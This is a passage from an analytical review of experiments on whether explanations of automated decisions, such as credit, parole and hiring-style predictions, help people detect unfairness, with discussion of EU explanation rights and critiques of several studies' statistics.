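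Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023) dispute the theory in *A social identity model of system attitudes (SIMSA)*, arguing that disadvantaged people can support a system for several other reasons, none of which requires a separate need to justify it. On either account, explanations may fail to change the minds of people who defend a system that disadvantages them.

This objection is largely correct, but it applies only to giving people explanations and nothing else. A bank that tells applicants the truth should also give them a way to appeal. In the experiment about Kim's loan, being able to appeal raised perceived procedural fairness more than explanations did. Even without an appeal, some applicants can apply to another lender, warn their friends or contact a journalist. A single complaint may start an investigation that helps people who never knew they had a problem. It also seems wrong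 to let the lender decide that its customers are happier not knowing, since the lender benefits from their ignorance.

### The legal purpose of explanations

European law doesn't treat approval as the purpose of an explanation. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case of an Austrian woman known as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, 2025). Her credit score was in fact good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). CK complained, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic of its assessment.

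According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an explanation must enable a person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". This is close to the first premise, because it treats an explanation as a basis for action. A letter that persuaded CK to accept the refusal without understanding it would fail this criterion, even if she thought the refusal was fair.

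MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the ruling also requires a company to describe the "procedure and principles" in a way that lets people understand which of their personal data it used. A company can't simply withhold information it considers a trade secret. It must inform an authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. An official summary of the judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), lists checking the accuracy of the information among the issues in the case. Accuracy matters because a clear but false explanation gives an applicant little basis for a challenge.

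Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, creates a related right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when a decision relies on certain high-risk AI systems and has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Nothing in the article is about making people more satisfied with the result.

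Enabling people to challenge decisions is not quite the same aim as calibrating their perceptions of fairness. The law protects people like CK whether or not the system is fair in general. A lender could approve women and men at equal rates and still refuse an applicant because of an error in her file. An explanation that helped her find the error would serve its legal purpose without showing whether the lender was fair overall. If the lender instead discriminated through a proxy feature, an applicant might correctly understand every factor in her refusal and still have no reason to suspect discrimination.

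## Whether explanations help people tell fair systems from unfair ones

Schoeffer and Kuehl planned their lending experiment to test whether an explanation can give applicants good reason to be suspicious. Other researchers have varied how fair a system is, or how much people learn about its unfairness. Unlike the man who wanted $71,000, participants in almost all of these other experiments judged decisions about somebody else.

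### Biased and corrected predictions of reoffending

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) reports the earlier experiment most like the planned one. It compared two models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, both based on the Florida records behind the dispute over COMPAS. In the model trained on the raw records, being African American raised the predicted risk. For the other model, the researchers first altered the records to reduce this bias, which changed the weight of race from 0.177 to −0.036, where zero means no effect.

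They recruited 160 American online workers. Each read six cases from one of the models, with one of the four styles of explanation that Binns and colleagues described, and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made each prediction. Besides the bias of the whole model, the experiment included unfairness to particular defendants. In two of each participant's six cases, the raw-data model would have made the opposite prediction if the defendant had been of the other race.

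People rated the corrected model fairer than the biased one, and they rated predictions fairer when race made no difference to them. The explanation styles that concern a particular case (sensitivity and case-based) seemed to reveal race-dependent predictions better than the styles that describe the model or its data in general (input influence and demographic). That makes sense for the sensitivity style, which told people explicitly that the software would have predicted something else for a white defendant.

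The evidence about explanation styles is modest, though. In the main analysis, only the difference between sensitivity and input influence explanations was clearly significant. Dodge and colleagues suggest that different styles may suit different fairness problems, but they don't identify one that better revealed the bias of the model as a whole.

The race-dependent cases were also borderline, with the raw-data model's confidence in its predictions averaging only about 52%. The case-based explanations gave the percentage of identical defendants whose records matched the prediction, so these explanations tended to look weak in borderline cases. Someone might have given a low rating because the prediction was so uncertain, without thinking about race.

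A third of the participants thought using race was fair or didn't object to it. They didn't rate the biased model as less fair than the corrected one, and the sensitivity explanations didn't trouble them. They may have understood the explanations, but their ratings didn't distinguish the models because they didn't accept the researchers' standard. Schoeffer and Kuehl hoped to detect this problem by asking people what would trouble them.

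Everyone in the experiment received an explanation, so it provides evidence of separation but not of overall shift.

### Bias through a proxy feature

Dodge and colleagues' participants could see race among the inputs. American lenders can't legally use gender, so a biased lending model is more likely to rely on a proxy for it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) compared models that used gender directly with models that used the borrower's university, which was sometimes a women's college. They took real loans from the website Prosper and assigned each borrower a gender so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time.

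The participants were 350 Americans who acted as decision-makers. Each saw ten applicants with a model's predictions and judged who would repay on time. The model always predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants also saw a chart showing how much each input counted for or against the applicant.

Afterwards, all participants learned that the model had failed the 80% rule, because it approved women at about two-thirds the rate of men. Some participants with the university model also learned which colleges were associated with women. All participants then judged ten more applicants. The table shows which changes were statistically significant. "Equality" here means how close participants came to approving women and men at the same rate.

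| What people received | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, compared with none | Model seemed less fair; equality fell | Equality fell |
| News of the bias, without explanations | No change | No change |
| News of the bias and of the link to gender, without explanations | Not tested | Model seemed less fair |
| News of the bias, with explanations | More women approved, but no clear change in equality | Model seemed less fair; equality rose |
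| News of the bias and of the link to gender, with explanations | Not tested | Model seemed less fair; equality rose |

Explanations helped people notice the bias when the word "gender" appeared on the chart, but not when university was a proxy for gender. A chart showing that attending Bryn Mawr counted against someone reveals gender bias only to people who know that Bryn Mawr is a women's college. One participant thought it might be a women's college, but couldn't tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating.

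Some people instead took the chart as information about the college. One wrote that a women's college graduate "didn't go to a good college". Goyal and colleagues had deliberately chosen liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, so the explanation gave people a justification for the bias.

More surprisingly, explanations made decisions less equal even when people could see that the model used gender. Participants with explanations thought the model less fair but still approved fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a model's predictions. A simpler reason may be that the task was to predict repayment, and women in this dataset were less likely to repay on time because the researchers had designed the dataset that way. Explanations made participants' predictions more accurate. Someone could disapprove of the model's use of gender and still think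 its prediction was probably right.

Telling people about the bias and the proxy made their decisions more equal if they also had explanations. But people given the explanations and both disclosures did not make significantly more equal decisions than people given none of it, so the disclosures mostly seem to have undone the harm from the explanations. The disclosures more clearly improved perceptions, since people with all the information were much more likely to recognise that the model was unfair.

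There are two reasons for caution about that benefit. First, all the participants learned about the bias halfway through, just after being asked whether the AI was fair to different genders, so the question or ten rounds of practice could account for some of the change. Second, every model in the experiment was biased, so a lower rating was always the right response. We therefore can't tell whether the disclosures helped people tell fair models from biased ones or would have made them suspicious of any model. A warning that universities can stand in for gender might lower the rating of a fair lender just as much.

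### Heat maps of faces

In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) trained three face-recognition models on synthetic faces. The fair model learned from a balanced set. The other two learned from sets in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. Forty people then each made 32 comparisons of the models using heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a model most.

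People chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, when the other model was trained on dark-skinned faces seen only from the front. When the other model was trained on a restricted set of light-skinned faces, they chose that biased model 58.1% of the time. Their confidence didn't reliably match the models' fairness either.

The preference for the biased model was statistically significant, but the test seems to have treated every choice as independent, although each person made many. If a few people consistently preferred one sort of picture, the evidence for that preference is weaker than it appears. The near-even split is easier to believe. The bias in this experiment came from photographs missing from the training data, and a heat map can show that a model relied on someone's nose but not which photographs were missing.

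### When lower fairness ratings change decisions

A decision-maker who recognises that a system is unfair can respond, for example by overriding its recommendations. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested whether such responses improve decisions. In their experiment, which also appears in Schöffer's dissertation, highlighting gendered words led to much lower fairness ratings than highlighting task-relevant ones (2.54 versus 3.53 out of 5).

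The 600 participants each read 14 short online biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer. An AI system recommended an answer. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw highlighted words such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and a third group saw the recommendation with highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "dance". The highlights came from two real models with separate vocabularies, but the researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same answer. All six of the AI's mistakes fitted gender stereotypes. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

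People overrode more recommendations when they saw gendered words than when they saw task-relevant ones. Across the groups with explanations, people who rated the AI as least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who rated it as most fair. But people who rated the AI as less fair weren't any better at choosing which recommendations to override. They rejected more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones, in about the same proportion. Accuracy was 59% without explanations, 57% with task-relevant words and 58% with gendered words, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The AI alone was right about eight of the 14 biographies, or 57%.

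Highlighting gendered words did make the decisions fairer by one standard. Without explanations, people mistook 41% of the female professors for teachers, but only 22% of the male ones. Gendered highlights cut this gap from about 19 points to 10, while task-relevant highlights widened it. Schoeffer and colleagues attribute the improvement to a shift in errors between women and men. People who saw that the AI was using gender became more likely to call a woman a professor, whether or not she was one, and to call a man a teacher.

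This helped because the AI's mistakes followed stereotypes. If a model had instead used gendered words to correct for a bias in its data, the same reaction would have put the bias back.

The ratings are also hard to score as right or wrong. Both models gave the same 14 answers, so the one-point gap between their ratings on a five-point scale was a mistake by any standard that considers only outcomes, but it was justified by a standard that forbids using gender. The explanations helped people apply the rule against using gender but misled them about whether the outcomes were fair. A company could exploit this by highlighting harmless words, which would make people think better of the system and follow it more.

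In a different setting, people who could see a system's bias followed it. In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) asked online workers to act as travel agents bidding for one-night stays in New York. The host had a secret minimum price. A bid below it earned nothing, while a successful bid earned the participant half the difference between the client's budget and the bid, so the best strategy was to guess the minimum and bid just above it. The analysis covered 459 people.

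Some people had no help. Others saw an estimate of the minimum price from an AI model with either a strong or a weak racial bias, and half of these people also saw colours marking how each detail had affected the estimate. With the strongly biased model, the colours showed that the host being Black lowered the estimate considerably.

Fairness here meant offering the same share of the client's budget to Black and white hosts. Both the strongly biased model and explanations made bids less equal. For a pair of nearly identical listings that differed in the host's race, the median participant without explanations bid the same amount for both. With explanations, the median bid for the Black host was lower by 3.6% of the budget, or about $7 on a $200 budget. Across all listings, the median difference was 1.1% without explanations and 2.3% with them.

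Wang and colleagues suggest that explanations led people to justify the bias as a hidden pattern in the data. The pattern was real, as Black hosts charged $135 a night on average and white hosts $162 for comparable listings. The explanation therefore gave participants a hint about how to earn more, and they may have noticed the bias and profited from it. Nobody asked them how fair the model was, so the experiment doesn't show whether they missed the unfairness or saw it and didn't mind. When participants later bid without the AI, the groups no longer differed significantly.

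This may also help explain why gendered words made people resist the AI in the biography experiment, while the loan and rental explanations led people to follow it. In the loan and rental data, group membership predicted the answer, and following the bias improved people's guesses. In the 14 biographies, calling women teachers and men professors would have been wrong more often than right. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess, but it suggests that revealing bias in an explanation won't make decisions fairer if the decision-maker gains from the bias.

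### Warnings about bias

If people often miss bias in an ordinary explanation, showing them the bias directly may help. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, to decide whether to grant parole to imaginary prisoners. Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart of how strongly the AI was biased and against which ethnic group. A decision counted as correct if it granted parole to someone who had not gone on to reoffend, or denied it to someone who had.

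Daish and colleagues measured unfairness as the difference in each participant's accuracy between groups, for example if someone was right about 75% of the white prisoners and 50% of the Black ones. They report that these differences were smallest with the chart, for both race and sex, and conclude that the chart made decisions fairer.

This comparison is flawed because participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts. The researchers ignored the direction of each difference, so differences due to luck raise the average instead of cancelling out. Someone who judges only four prisoners of each race will often get one more right in one group than in the other, which is a difference of 25 percentage points. Luck matters less with more decisions. The last column of the table shows the average difference we would expect from unbiased people who are right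 60% of the time, as these participants were.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported racial difference in accuracy | Expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| Recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| Recommendation and chart of bias | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues write that they ruled out this problem with a simulation before the study. But the reported differences are weak evidence that the charts had any effect, because they are no larger than chance would produce and shrink at about the same rate.

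Even a sound result would not have been evidence of calibration. The researchers generated the charts with random numbers, so the bias shown in a chart was unrelated to the recommendation next to it. They also did not compare decisions made under charts of strong and weak bias, which would have shown whether people responded to the amount of bias or became more careful on seeing the word "bias". At most, the experiment tests the effect of a general warning.

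After watching a short video about how to read the charts, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They also found the version with charts harder to use. A lender that put such a chart in its letters should expect many applicants to misread it.

### Arguments for and against

Another approach is to give people reasons on both sides. Palod and colleagues tested this in their experiment with exam answers, in which half of the AI's answers were wrong. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. In the table, "false trust" is the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong.

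| What people saw with the answer | Answers accepted | Correct judgments | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Argument for it | 66.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 58.5% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 64.5% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations created false trust. Their figures don't fit this well. People who saw full reasoning traces made just as many correct judgments as people who saw two-sided arguments. Both groups accepted right answers about 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with about six points for people who saw only the answer. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, which the researchers attribute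 in a footnote to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

The two-sided arguments and the traces improved people's judgments about equally (separation, in the terms used for fairness ratings), but only the traces also made people accept more answers overall (an upward shift). This gives the two-sided arguments an advantage when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

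Each group had 25 people who gave eight answers each, so the improvement from 53.8% to 60.4% is about 13 more correct judgments out of 200, which could be chance. The participants most like a loan applicant are those who said they couldn't solve a problem. Among them, people with full traces did slightly better (58.9%) than people with two-sided arguments (56.7%).

People were poor judges of what helped them. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, the two-sided arguments 72% and the full trace only 57%. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, although only half of all the answers were right.

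It's unclear how far this applies to fairness. An exam answer is right or wrong, and someone who knows a little physics can sometimes see which argument is better. A lender could set out the arguments for and against the fairness of its model, but it would be writing the case against itself, and an applicant could weigh the two arguments only if they included the relevant facts.

### What people need to know

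*Explaining Models* and the loan experiment suggest that people can recognise unfairness when an explanation contains the right fact in a form they understand. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly treats supervising AI systems as detecting signals, which people can do only if they can notice the relevant cues. The relevant cue depends on the kind of unfairness.

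| Kind of unfairness | What would reveal it | Could an explanation of one decision contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system had the applicant's details wrong | The details it used | Yes |
| The decision depended on a protected trait | Whether it would have been different for someone of another gender or race | Yes |
| The decision depended on a proxy | Which inputs counted, and which of them are linked to the trait | Only if it adds facts about other people |
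| Groups have different approval rates | The rate for each group | Only if it adds statistics |
| People who would repay have different chances in different groups | Approval rates among people who would repay | Only if it adds statistics, which the lender may not have |

An applicant can tell if the lender has got her income wrong. She can also object if the lender admits in its letter that a man with the same details would have got the loan. To judge anything further down the table, she needs information about other people.

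A woman who is refused a loan learns very little from the refusal about whether the lender approves men and women at equal rates. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the lender approves 50% of men but only 42% of women, and a 90% chance that it approves 50% of both. The lender would refuse her 58% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, so a refusal should raise her estimate of the first case from 10% to about 11%. A full explanation of which inputs counted against her won't help much either if those inputs would count against anyone.

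A handful of cases isn't much better. In the loan experiment, participants saw the model decide in favour of three of five men and two of five women. A lender that gave everyone the same 50% chance would decide in favour of more men than women in about 38% of such samples. A researcher would need the results of roughly 600 men and 600 women to have a good chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 42%.

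Even extreme discrimination is hard to see case by case. In the bar exam experiment, no participant worked out from eight cases that the model failed every Black man and passed everyone else. Correll and colleagues counted 19 comments that described the model as fair, and one participant wrote that it had "no racial or gender bias".

The arrangement of information can also affect whether people notice unfairness. In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* (1994), people read about the qualifications and salaries of women and men in ten departments of an imaginary company. They easily spotted discrimination when the better-qualified gender earned less within the same department, but found it harder to spot when no single department showed this reversal and they had to combine departments to see it.

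A lender could save applicants this work by publishing approval rates for women and men side by side. But people may not know how to use a statistic on its own. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, learning that the model had failed the 80% rule did not significantly change how fair it seemed to people who had no explanations. Participants thought the university model less fair only when they also learned how a college could stand in for gender, or saw how much the college had counted in the decision.

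Group statistics helped people somewhat to tell a fair system from an unfair one in an experiment that included both. Mechanical Turk workers who saw unequal error rates rated the algorithm as less fair than those who saw equal ones, and the gap may have been wider when the organisation was open about how it worked. But these workers were judging a decision about themselves, and their own results affected their ratings more than the error rates did.
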